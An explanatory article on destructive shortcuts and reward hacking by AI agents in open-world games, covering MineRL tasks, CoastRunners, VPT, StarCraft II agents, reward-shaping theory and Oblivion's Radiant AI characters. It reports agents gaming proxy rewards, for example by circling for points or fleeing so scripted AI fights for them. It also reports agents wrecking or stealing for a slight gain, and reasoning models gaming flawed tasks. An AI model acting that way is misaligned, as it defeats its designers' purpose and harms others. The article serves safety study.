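# Destructive shortcuts by AI agents in open-world games

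## What is a destructive shortcut in an open-world game?

An AI agent takes a destructive shortcut when it tears down a structure, takes someone else's goods or exhausts a shared resource to reach its goal faster than it would by the steps its designers intended. Such shortcuts are often available in open-world games, which give players a large, persistent, changeable world and many routes to any goal. Researchers use these games to study how AI agents explore, plan and gather resources. The best-known example in AI research is Minecraft, in which players dig up blocks and build with them. Destructive shortcuts are one form of a wider problem in AI safety, in which a system can meet the literal terms of its task and still defeat the task's purpose.

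Suppose a designer tells an agent to collect logs and starts it at the edge of a village. The forest is a minute's walk away, but the nearest house has logs in its walls, so the agent chops those out and damages a villager's home. This example is invented, but its rules are close to those of a real training task. MineRL is a software package that turns Minecraft into a training environment, and MineRL's *General Information* describes a task called Treechop, in which the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe, earns +1 for each log it obtains, and stops at 64. The designers did not need to specify that the logs must come from trees, because they started the agent in a forest. In the village, the same reward rule would give the agent as much for a log from a wall as for a log from a tree.

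Most of the vocabulary for describing destructive shortcuts comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error in which behaviour that earned a higher numerical reward becomes more likely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard picture, in which an agent interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as an image of the screen, along with a numerical reward, and takes an action, such as a keystroke. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has seen and done so far into probabilities for the next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, which in Treechop is collecting the 64th log.

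The designer of the village task wants wood and an intact village, but the program only counts logs. The log count is a proxy reward, which is the reward actually computed in place of what the designer wants. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means earning a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal version from 2022. Let Ĵ be the proxy reward that a policy can expect to collect and J* the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies A and B with Ĵ(A) > Ĵ(B) and J*(A) < J*(B). In the village task, A strips houses and B walks to the forest. Both end with 64 logs, so A earns a higher proxy reward only if time counts, for instance because later rewards weigh less than early ones.

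### The boat in the lagoon

The standard example of reward hacking predates most of this work. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described an agent that OpenAI had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for completing it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

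OpenAI's researchers concluded that designers often cannot specify exactly what they want, so they fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, argues that the layout of the course also mattered, because the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. Designers therefore have to examine the reward and the world together, and an open world is much harder to examine than a race course.

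### What makes open worlds prone to shortcuts

Minecraft players can get most items in more than one way, such as gathering, crafting, trading for or simply taking them. *Optimus-2* (2025) counts 975 obtainable items in version 1.16.5. The controls do not distinguish between these methods. In Treechop, the agent uses the same "attack" command on an oak, a wall or a villager.

Items also depend on one another. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires smelted iron, which requires a furnace and a stone pickaxe, and so on back to the first log. MineRL's ObtainDiamond task rewards the agent the first time it obtains each of twelve items in this chain. A log earns 1, an iron ingot 128, and the diamond 1,024. Adding rewards for intermediate progress to make a hard task learnable is called reward shaping. An agent could skip steps in the chain by taking an item that already exists in somebody's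 house. A chest in a village smithy can hold iron ingots, and under the rule as worded, an ingot from a smashed chest earns the same 128 as one the agent mined and smelted.

Whether a shortcut is destructive can also depend on who owned the ingot. An ordinary Minecraft chest has no owner, so anyone who opens it can empty it. MineRL shows the agent its inventory as a count of each type of item. Stealing an ingot and smelting one both raise the ingot count by one, so a reward computed from those counts is the same for both. Human players mostly refrain from stealing anyway, out of manners or fear of other players. According to Dharna and colleagues, an AI agent is bound only by what the designers implemented.

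Damage in such a world also lasts. A block that the agent removes stays removed, and on a shared server this affects the other players. The agent itself may not face the consequences. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) notes that every MineRL run begins in a newly generated world, so an agent in training never returns to a village it wrecked in an earlier episode. Wrecking the village hurts the agent only if the loss matters before the episode ends.

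### A three-part test

A destructive shortcut meets three conditions: the result earns reward, the agent skips a step that the designers intended, and others lose something they value. Four cases show how some of these conditions can hold without the others.

| Case | Does the result earn reward? | Does the agent skip an intended step? | Do others lose something of value? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
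| Felling a wild tree | Yes | No | No | Ordinary play |
| Dismantling a house for its logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Destructive shortcut |
| Exploiting a crafting bug | Yes | Yes | No | Reward hack that destroys nothing |
| Breaking a block by mistake | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Accident |

The crafting bug occurred in practice when VPT, a Minecraft agent that OpenAI trained, collected rewards for items it had not properly made. This was a nuisance to the researchers, but it did not harm any villagers in the game.

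Some of the other answers depend on the setting. Nobody owns a wild tree, but on a crowded server where everyone needs wood and nobody replants, cutting down the last one deprives every other player of wood. If the designers expected players to replant, the agent has also skipped a step, and cutting down a tree, which would be ordinary play in another setting, is a destructive shortcut.

Mistakes are less separate from the other categories than the table suggests. EleutherAI, an open research group, trained a simple agent to break wood in Minetester, its training environment for a Minecraft-like game. At first the agent tended to act at random, and the blocks it broke very rarely carried a reward. Reinforcement learning starts from random actions like these. If one happens to knock a log out of a wall, the +1 reward makes the agent more likely to repeat it, and after enough episodes the accident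 becomes a policy. The test therefore applies to what an agent does reliably, since a single broken block is weak evidence.

The third condition needs somebody to decide what counts as a loss. In BASALT, a Minecraft competition where human judges replace a reward function, one task is to build a new house in a village without harming the village. The organisers' instructions, which *BEDD* (2023) reproduces, give examples of harm, namely taking animals from existing pens, damaging existing houses or farms, and attacking villagers.

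The second condition depends even more on the designers. Another BASALT task asks the agent to find a cave, and MineRL's description forbids digging down from the surface to reach one. Digging down is a normal technique for players who want diamonds, and only the rule makes it a cheat here. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes two unexpected solutions. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which no expert expected and which helped it win. A robot arm whose reward was the height of a red block's bottom face flipped the block over instead of stacking it on a blue one. The paper places such solutions on a spectrum and argues that nobody has an objective way to tell the desirable ones from the undesirable. A researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm works may even count the flipped block as good news. A record of an agent's actions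 therefore cannot by itself establish that the agent took a destructive shortcut. One also needs to know what the designers wanted, and in many game experiments they wrote down very little about it.

### Side effects, wrong goals and plain incompetence

Several other failures can cause the same damage as a destructive shortcut. The closest is the side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and the reward does not count. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path, though breaking the vase earns it nothing. The paper treats reward hacking separately, as an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts its spirit. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can shut its eyes.

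An agent that dismantles a house for its logs is both hacking its reward and causing a side effect. It earns reward for the logs, and the reward doesn't account for the damage to the house. An agent that tramples a wheat field on its way to the forest, then fells trees as intended, has caused a side effect without hacking its reward. Amodei and colleagues expected both problems to become more common as environments grew more complex, and open worlds add complexity.

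In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the agent learns the wrong goal even when the reward is entirely correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the usual example, in which a video game agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) limits the term to cases where the system still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new situation, but its behaviour fits some other goal. If the system lacks those capabilities, the failure is incompetence, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls "capability misgeneralization".

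A case from Minecraft tests these distinctions. Jucys and colleagues placed a brown-clothed villager under tree leaves and logs and penned it in with invisible blocks. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes, VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk and punched it to death, which takes about 20 blows. They call this goal misgeneralisation and describe the set-up as contrived. When villagers were free to move, VPT sometimes attacked them, but they ran away and it stopped. The case could also be described as a recognition error, since VPT seems to have been seeking wood throughout and to have misjudged where it was. Either way, it is not a destructive shortcut, because killing a villager yields no logs and brought VPT no closer to its reward.

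These causes can occur together, as when a designer specifies a goal badly and the agent then generalises badly from what it learned. Distinguishing them still matters because they need different fixes. Rewarding only logs that come from trees would address the case of the dismantled house, but not that of the villager under the leaves.

### Programmed, trained and prompted agents

The word "agent" covers three kinds of system in this field, and they arrive at destructive behaviour by different mechanisms.

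Programmed agents are game characters whose developers wrote their goals by hand, along with rules for choosing actions that meet those goals. They receive no reward and don't learn. If one takes bread from a neighbour's table, it does so because of the rules its programmers wrote or left out. For these agents, the first condition of the test must therefore be "the act satisfies the programmed goal".

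Trained agents learn all or much of their policy by reinforcement learning (RL) in the game itself. Reward hacking, in the strict sense, applies to these agents. VPT is one of them, although it did not learn by RL alone. OpenAI first trained it to imitate 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then used RL for more than 230,000 hours of game time to train it to make a diamond pickaxe. VPT does not ordinarily behave as it did in the village. According to Jucys and colleagues, it begins an episode by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs, which is probably close to what its designers wanted.

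An experiment can also involve both a programmed and a trained agent. In an account published by Dharna and colleagues, Jakob Foerster recalls RL agents that were supposed to learn to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Instead, they learned to leave the area in which they had control, at which point the game's own scripted AI took over the fighting. The reward went up, and for a while the researchers thought training was going well.

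Prompted agents are language models that play by issuing commands or writing code, usually without any training in that game. The agent in *Ghost in the Minecraft* (2023) works this way and has completed every step from collecting logs to obtaining a diamond. Rewards from the game don't adjust such a model, so the first condition concerns the instruction or whatever score the experimenters keep. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which a model learns during RL training, from specification gaming at deployment, where a trained model exploits flaws in its task. It acknowledges that specification gaming may often develop from reward hacking, since a language model can carry over habits from RL on quite different tasks.

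A prompt can also indicate where to get wood, which a log counter doesn't record. In *S-Agents* (2024), where language models work as a team in Minecraft, the prompt includes a worked example of collecting ten pieces of wood, and its analysis begins with finding trees.

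## Why can destroying or taking things be the best way to earn a reward?

Whether an agent gains by dismantling a house depends on what the reward counts and how quickly and reliably each method earns it. In a smaller version of the village task, for example, the agent starts beside a house and receives a reward of 1 when it holds eight logs, which ends the episode. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the result and not on how the agent reached it. Walking to the forest and felling trees takes 100 steps, while pulling logs out of the house wall takes 20.

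RL training usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step the agent takes to reach it. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99^100, or about 0.37, by the 100-step forest route and 0.99^20, or about 0.82, by the 20-step house route. An agent that maximises discounted reward will therefore take the wall apart.

Suppose the designers impose a penalty p at step 20, when the agent pulls out the eighth log. The house route is now worth 0.99^20 × (1 − p). It falls below the forest route only if 1 − p is less than 0.99^80, so p must exceed 1 − 0.99^80, or about 0.55. A penalty of 0.5, half the reward, would not save the house. The threshold also depends on the discount factor γ and the length of the forest route, which have nothing to do with the house. With γ = 0.999, a penalty of 0.08 is enough. If γ stays at 0.99 and the forest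 route takes 300 steps, the penalty has to exceed 0.94.

The result does not depend on discounting. It also holds if the designers instead subtract 0.01 from the agent's reward for every step. Even if time has no effect on the reward, the house route can still be better if it is more reliable. For example, night might sometimes fall on the way to the forest, so that the agent gets its logs there 70 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent at the wall.

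| What favours the house | Value of the forest route | Value of the house route | Penalty that changes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.99 per step | 0.37 | 0.82 | Above 0.55 |
| Cost of 0.01 per step | 1 − 1.00 = 0 | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| Success rates of 70% and 95% | 0.70 | 0.95 | Above 0.25 |

The last row assumes that the agent receives the penalty on every attempt, successful or not. If both routes always worked and time didn't matter, they would tie at 1, and even a tiny penalty for damaging the house would make the trees the better choice. Without a penalty, the agent could still learn to break the wall despite the tie, because an RL agent learns from what it happens to try, and the wall is nearer than the trees.

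### Why reward shaping does not change the choice

A designer might prefer to guide the agent towards the trees with reward shaping, but careless shaping creates new shortcuts. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper of the same name, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward each time it rode towards the goal.

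Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a more promising state usually earns something, and moving back costs something. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extras add up to

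γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes, in the mathematicians' term. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains, and that depends on the starting state alone.

In the log task, let Φ be 0.5 in the forest and 0 everywhere else, and let the agent enter the forest at step 60. Entering adds 0.495 to the reward, or about 0.27 after discounting. Each further step among the trees subtracts 0.005, and the last step subtracts 0.5 as the potential drops to zero. After discounting, these penalties also total about 0.27, so the forest route is still worth 0.37 and the house route 0.82.

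A potential that tracks the condition of the house would fail in the same way. An agent that breaks the wall loses the potential at that point, while an agent that spares it loses the potential when the episode ends. After discounting, both have lost exactly Φ(s_0). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this kind of shaping preserves the order of all policies by total reward, not just which one is best. A designer therefore can't use it to move the forest route ahead of the house route.

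The guarantee has conditions. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical result covers a potential that stays fixed during training, whereas many current methods revise theirs as the agent learns. The potential must also be zero at the end of an episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that researchers commonly train in episodes of finite length, which may end in states with nonzero potential, and this can change the best policy. If the designers let an intact house keep its potential at the end, the shaping would favour the forest, but only because they had added a new reward for the intact house.

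Potential-based shaping does affect learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. A well-chosen potential could therefore send the agent to the forest early in training. If training stopped then, the house might survive, although the wall would still be the better way to earn the reward.

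This method does prevent the kind of loop that the cyclist found. Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, trained an agent to walk through a simulated building to the spot shown in a photograph. An earlier team's reward included a bonus for turning towards the goal, available only within a set distance of it. The agent learned to walk into that zone, turn to face the goal, walk out, turn back and repeat this without ever ending the episode. Yadav and colleagues rewrote the bonus as a difference of potentials, so that the agent lost whatever it had gained inside the zone when it left, and the looping stopped. They suspect that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it only appears when training is done at a large enough scale.

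### Earning a reward for the same log twice

Suppose the designers replace the single reward for eight logs with a reward of 1 for every log the agent picks up, let the episode continue indefinitely, and allow the agent to place logs as well as mine them. The agent could then earn 1 repeatedly by placing a log and mining it again, which would leave the house intact but bring in no new wood. If each round takes five steps, the discounted total approaches 0.99^5 / (1 − 0.99^5), or about 19, while eight different logs could earn at most 8.

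The loop is impossible in Treechop, even though that task also gives +1 per log. According to MineRL, the agent can only attack, jump, sneak, sprint, turn the camera and walk in four directions. It cannot place a block, so it cannot put a log back, and the episode ends at 64 logs in any case.

Other tasks in the package are easier to exploit. MineRL offers designers two ready-made rewards, one given every time the agent collects an item and one given only the first time. ObtainDiamondDense rewards the agent every time it obtains an item on the way to a diamond. Obtaining cobblestone is worth 16 points, and the agent can also place it, so under the rule as worded an agent could keep placing and mining the same stone for points until the episode ends.

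The ordinary ObtainDiamond task should reward each item once, but in version 0.2.4 it did not. In *Repeated reward for logs and furnace*, a thread on the forum of the competition platform AIcrowd, a user reported that the task gave a reward whenever the number of logs or furnaces in the inventory rose from 0 to 1. Placing a furnace and breaking it earned 32 points each time. Fifty rounds would have earned 1,600 points, more than the 1,571 available for the whole chain of items, including the diamond. The developers confirmed the fault and announced a fix for version 0.2.5. A person found this loop by experimenting with the task, so it is evidence of a flaw in the reward, not of a trained agent's behavior.

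Rewarding each item only once stops the agent from earning the same reward repeatedly, but it can still favor one route over another. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone. In the log task, a designer might add a single bonus of 0.5 for the first log to help the agent learn. If the agent can get that log from the wall at step 6 or in the forest at step 86, discounting reduces the earlier bonus less, and the house route's lead grows from about 0.45 to about 0.71.

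### Why almost any proxy can fail

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any proxy reward could be safe to optimise without matching the true reward exactly. Under their definition, introduced earlier, a proxy is hackable in a given environment if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, where both policies come from a set Π that the agent might follow. The log reward is hackable in this sense. If the true reward also subtracts 1 at step 20 for a ruined house, the house route is truly worth 0 and the forest route still 0.37, but the proxy ranks the house route higher.

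Their main result concerns the set of all stationary policies, meaning those that choose among actions, possibly at random, by looking only at the current state. Call a reward trivial if every policy earns the same under it. Write J₁ and J₂ for the total discounted rewards that a policy can expect under two reward functions R₁ and R₂. If both functions are non-trivial and the pair is unhackable on that set, then for any two policies π and π′ in it

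J₁(π) < J₁(π′) if and only if J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

To be unhackable, a proxy reward must rank every policy the same way the true reward does. A proxy that omits a difference that matters is still hackable, even if it was not designed to reverse any ranking.

The result is so strong because it covers policies that act partly by chance. Take the log task without discounting or step penalties, and suppose that ruining the house lowers the true reward by 0.5. The forest route scores 1 under both the proxy and the true reward, idling scores 0 under both, and the house route scores 1 under the proxy but 0.5 under the true reward. Among these three policies, the proxy's only error is to tie the forest and house routes, so it never reverses the true order. Now add a policy that goes to the forest 70 per cent of the time and otherwise idles. It scores 0.7 under both rewards. The proxy now reverses the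 true order, because it puts the house route above this policy (1 to 0.7) when the true reward puts it below (0.5 to 0.7).

A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so small changes in its probabilities can change whether its value is higher or lower than another policy's. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when Π contains only policies whose proxy reward is within some small margin of the best. It does not hold for finite sets of policies, where a proxy can differ non-trivially from the true reward and still be unhackable, as the three-policy version of the log task illustrates.

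How much this theorem matters in practice is open to dispute. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical but calls it particularly strict, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of just one pair of policies, even if training would never lead an agent from one to the other. Their example of a harmless reversal is an agent that could solve climate change but is only learning to wash dishes. They also describe experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

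RL agents often settle on policies that are not the best available, so an agent in the village might never discover that it can take logs from the wall. But it could also discover this late in training, after it has come to look trustworthy. In some experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the proxy reward and the true reward rose together for a while, and then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Similarly, an agent could learn to fell trees in its first thousand episodes and only later start taking logs from houses.

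### Damage that the reward does not count

Amodei and colleagues argue that an incomplete reward is dangerous because an objective that focuses on one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest. The reward formula in the log task has no term for the house, so the agent chooses as if the house had a weight of zero, even though the designers never decided that it was worthless.

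When damage has a weight of zero, the agent will accept any amount of it for even a slight gain. If dismantling the house took 99 steps instead of 20, it would be worth 0.3697, compared with 0.3660 for the forest, so the agent would still destroy somebody's home to save one step. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. They add that side effects are likely to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want, as a village does.

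Indifference alone does not lead to destruction. If the trees were closer than the house, an agent with the same reward would leave the wall alone. An agent may also have an indirect reason to preserve something that isn't part of its reward. A house gives shelter, and if monsters could kill the agent at night before it finished collecting wood, wrecking the house might lower its expected reward. Whether indifference leads to destruction therefore depends on the map and on how far into the future reward is counted.

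In practice, training often gives later harm too little weight to change the agent's choice. Suppose the game continues after the eighth log, and the agent loses reward for the ruined house only at step 500. Discounting shrinks that loss so much that it would have to exceed 69 for the agent to choose the forest, even though the whole task's reward is 1. If the episode ends with the eighth log, no loss is large enough, because training counts rewards only until the episode ends and so ignores later harm, such as a villager being left without a wall that night.

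### Are outcome rewards to blame?

The original reward in the log task failed because it didn't take into account whether the house was still standing. Suppose the agent earns its 1 only if it holds eight logs and the house is still standing when the episode ends. The house route is then worth 0 and the forest route 0.37, so the agent walks to the forest. This is still an outcome reward, since it depends only on the final state of the world and not on how the agent got there, so rewarding outcomes was not itself the problem.

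The way designers include the house in the reward matters. If they give a separate bonus b for a house still standing at the end of the episode, the forest route is worth 0.99^100 × (1 + b). The bonus must exceed about 1.23 for the forest route to be worth more than the house route, so a bonus of 1 would be too small. If designers instead reward the logs only if the house is still standing, they don't need to work out how large a bonus to give.

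Rewards for intermediate steps have also caused problems. The CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon because it earned points for hitting targets along the way. A reward only for finishing the race would have given it no reason to circle. The cyclist was also responding to a reward for progress. Both agents would have done better under an outcome reward if they could have learned from it, but learning from outcome rewards is difficult, which is why reward shaping exists.

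An outcome reward can in principle account for broken walls if it uses a fuller description of the final state, but this is not enough for stealing. Even a complete record of where every block and item ended up would not distinguish an ingot that the agent stole from one that a villager gave it. The designers would have to record ownership and consent as part of the state, or judge the agent's steps, which has its own difficulties.

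### Why designers cannot list everything that matters

Adding the house to the reward was easy because the example contained only one house and the designers already knew it was at risk. A real village also has fences, crops, animals, beds, chests and paths, and players can build things that no designer foresaw. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They compare this to the frame problem, an old problem in AI research about how to specify what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged thing.

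A reward can safely leave some things out, as Skalse and colleagues show with a cleaning robot. Suppose that cleaning each of three rooms has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are safe as long as everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. That condition is hard to meet in an open world. A reward for eight logs leaves out nearly everything else in a village, and those things together are worth far more than the logs.

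Even a short list needs definitions that a program can check, and each definition is another proxy with its own shortcuts. For example, the designers must decide how much of a house can be missing before it no longer counts as standing. If they tolerate the loss of up to a tenth of the blocks, an agent could take a tenth of every house in the village. If they only check for gaps, it could fill the holes with dirt.

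The designers would also need to choose a penalty for each kind of damage. A penalty of 0.6 protects the house when the logs earn 1 point. If the wall contained an iron ingot that earned 128 points, and taking it saved the same 80 steps, the penalty would have to exceed about 71. But a high penalty for breaking any block would discourage mining, which the game requires. With a general penalty for side effects, designers would not have to name every object, but they would still have to define which changes count.

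Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable as a proxy for people's wider values. A safe reward would therefore have to encode those values, which they consider challenging and perhaps intractable, though they caution against drawing firm conclusions from so strict a definition of hackability. They recommend restricting the policies available to the agent, limiting how hard training optimises the reward, or using methods that do not optimise a reward at all. Treechop already restricts the agent's policies modestly by starting it among trees and not letting it place blocks. Restricting policies in a whole open world would remove many of the choices that make it useful for research.

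## Did the characters in Oblivion steal and kill to finish their tasks?

The best-known case of programmed agents taking other people's goods comes from *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a fantasy role-playing game that Bethesda Softworks released in 2006. A system that Bethesda called Radiant AI controls the game's shopkeepers, guards and townspeople. Stories have circulated ever since that, during testing, addicts murdered their dealer, a gardener killed for a rake, and guards abandoned a town to look for food. There is good evidence that characters steal in the released game, but the evidence for the killings is much weaker.

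### How a character decides to eat

Bethesda planned from early on for characters in *Oblivion* to steal. In *Morrowind*, the previous game in the series, it took a lot of scripting to make a character named Fargoth sneak around, steal a ring and hide it in a tree stump. According to UESPWiki's *Oblivion Fan Interview*, from before the release, Bethesda's early goal for Radiant AI was for "that kind of thing" to happen without a script.

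Game Informer's *The Elder Scrolls IV Oblivion* (2004), a magazine preview, described a world of 1,000 characters who would each follow a daily schedule of eating, shopping and working. The schedule would set their goals but not how they met them. A peasant who wanted food would probably buy it if he had money. If he had none, he might steal it, possibly from the player, or hunt in the forest, where the guards could pursue him for poaching.

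The preview described what Bethesda hoped to build. The documentation for the Construction Set, the program for editing the game's world and characters, describes how characters choose what to do. Each character has a list of packages, which are sets of instructions with conditions for when to run them. According to a tutorial on the Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki, the game goes through the list from the top every hour and runs the first package whose schedule and conditions are met, without comparing it with the ones further down.

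One of these packages tells a character to eat. The Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Eat Package* explains that the character needs an ingredient that restores fatigue, and that one without any will try "buying, killing, stealing or finding it". If that fails, the character wanders and searches again from time to time. According to the tutorial, characters never starve, because Bethesda included meals only to make them look lifelike, so a character may steal food it doesn't need.

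Players disagree about whether characters can buy food. In the forum thread *ai problem*, the modder Vagrant0 (2010) suggested that a character who was sneaking around might have no money for food and so be forced to steal it. The blogger Paavo checked the claims about the system against the game in the essay *What Was Radiant AI, Anyway?* and found that characters can't buy things. If so, the released game lacks the most obvious lawful way to get food in the 2004 preview. A character with no food then has to find, hunt or steal it, and will steal more often than the preview suggests.

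### What keeps most characters honest

Three numbers strongly affect whether a character breaks the law or starts a fight. Responsibility and Aggression are set for each character, while Disposition measures how much a character likes another character or the player.

| Value | What it controls | Main thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Willingness to commit crimes and report them | At 30 or less, the character steals items needed for a task; at 100, the character reports crimes even with no guard present |
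| Aggression | Readiness to attack | At 0, the character never fights; at 5 or less, never attacks first; at 106 or more, attacks anyone in sight |
| Disposition | Liking for another character or the player | The character attacks when this falls more than 5 points below Aggression |

The thresholds for theft come from *Oblivion:Responsibility* and those for fighting from the article on Aggression, both on UESPWiki, a reference site that players maintain. A character with an Aggression of 50 attacks anyone toward whom their disposition, or liking, is below 45. This violence comes from dislike and need not serve any task, so a character who seems to have killed to get something may have attacked for this reason instead.

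Responsibility works differently from the penalties in the log task, which protected the house only if they were large enough. The documented rule excludes theft as an option for a character with a Responsibility of 50, even when the other options are failing.

The rule seems to have exceptions. On UESPWiki's *Oblivion talk:Responsibility* (2007), a discussion page that players added to for years, one player reported seeing Bazur gro-Gharz steal from an inn although his Responsibility is 50. In 2012 another user tested him and a second character by changing their values through the game's console, and concluded that characters also steal if their Sneak skill is higher than their Responsibility, unless Responsibility is 100. This would explain the sighting, but nobody on the page reports repeating the tests.

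The same page has a complaint from a player who had paid real money for an add-on castle, where a man-at-arms with a Responsibility of 100 was taking food from the player's crate. The user who ran the tests looked up the castle in the Construction Set and found that it had no owner, so under the game's rules the man-at-arms was not stealing. Oblivion records who owns things, which an ordinary Minecraft chest does not, but this protects only things that someone has assigned an owner.

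### Thefts that players have seen

Ongar the World-Weary regularly steals food at a tavern in Bruma in the released game, according to UESPWiki. PC Gamer's *The king of Elder Scrolls meme videos wishes Bethesda still made NPCs* describes a video of another thief, Ohtimbar, who complains to an innkeeper about how harsh the local fines are. Mid-conversation, he crouches, creeps to a nearby table and takes food while its owner protests loudly. He eats it as he keeps talking, then steals more and sneaks away. Bacon_, who made the video, says Ohtimbar's Responsibility is 0, probably by mistake.

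A PC Gamer writer saw a similar theft in the later remaster, when the vineyard worker Shameer stole a colleague's lunch. Shameer's Responsibility is exactly 30, so the theft favours UESPWiki's threshold for crime (30 or less) over the Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's (below 30). These cases are good evidence because the thieves are named characters whom other players can look for, and a known rule predicts what they do.

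Stealing food can also lead to a death that no character's goal required. Bacon_ explains that a character who steals can get a bounty but can't go to jail, so he has to pay a fine or resist arrest. If he doesn't have enough gold, the guards may kill him. The Escapist's *Oblivion NPCs Brought Their World to Life* recalls a character who crept up to another, picked their pocket and was killed by a guard with a sword. The writer assumed that the thief was hungry and had neither food nor money.

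Bethesda wanted some characters to steal, so not all of these thefts are destructive shortcuts. It may have intended Ongar's thefts, but Ohtimbar's probably resulted from an error in one setting.

### The addicts, the gardener and the guards

The story of the murdered dealer has the best source, a statement by Oblivion designer Emil Pagliarulo that GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* quotes. One quest for the Dark Brotherhood, the game's guild of assassins, involves a merchant who sells skooma, a drug. During testing, players would arrive to find him dead. Characters from the local skooma den wanted the drug, had none, and "were killing the merchant to get it".

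Pagliarulo was in a position to know, since Todd Howard, the game's executive producer, names him as the designer who worked on the Dark Brotherhood in an interview published in *Tales from the Edge of Oblivion* (Porter, 2006). The behaviour he describes also fits the Eat package, which lists killing among the ways to get food. If it happened as he tells it, it meets all three conditions of a destructive shortcut: the addicts got closer to their goal, they skipped the purchase, and the player lost a character needed for the quest.

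The released game doesn't support the story. Paavo notes that the addicts live in a locked cabin, where a player is unlikely to come across them. Three other characters visit the den, but Paavo examined their packages and found that none of the three carried skooma or had instructions to look for it. A reader of the essay replied that the test version could have had a package for skooma that worked like the one for food. Merchants keep their stock in hidden chests, so killing the dealer might not have produced any skooma, but the search could have treated the stock as if he were carrying it. That makes the story plausible, though it still depends on Pagliarulo's account of a version the public never played.

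The Escapist retells the other two stories without saying where they came from, and advises readers to be skeptical of some of these tales. In one, a character whose job was to rake leaves had no rake, so he murdered another character and took theirs. Characters with low Responsibility do steal items they need for their tasks, so the theft is believable. The killing is harder to explain, because the documentation mentions killing to get food but not to get tools.

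Paavo suspects that many of the odd stories come from another instruction, the Find package. According to the Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Find Package*, a character who runs it goes to a target and "activates" it, which means picking up an object, or talking to a person or fighting them if the character dislikes them. So a tester who saw one gardener kill another might have been watching a fight unrelated to the rake.

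In the last story, a hungry guard left his post to hunt, the other guards followed him, and the less responsible townspeople then went on a stealing spree. The documented rules could produce the hunting, since it is one way for a character to get food. But the rule for theft depends on a character's Responsibility and needs, and doesn't check for guards. Perhaps the townspeople were already stealing, and with the guards gone nobody stopped them.

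The general claim behind these stories has some support. According to The Escapist, the programmer Steve Meister confirmed that the developers had to stop certain characters from attacking each other. He doesn't seem to have said they were fighting over rakes, food or anything else they needed for a task.

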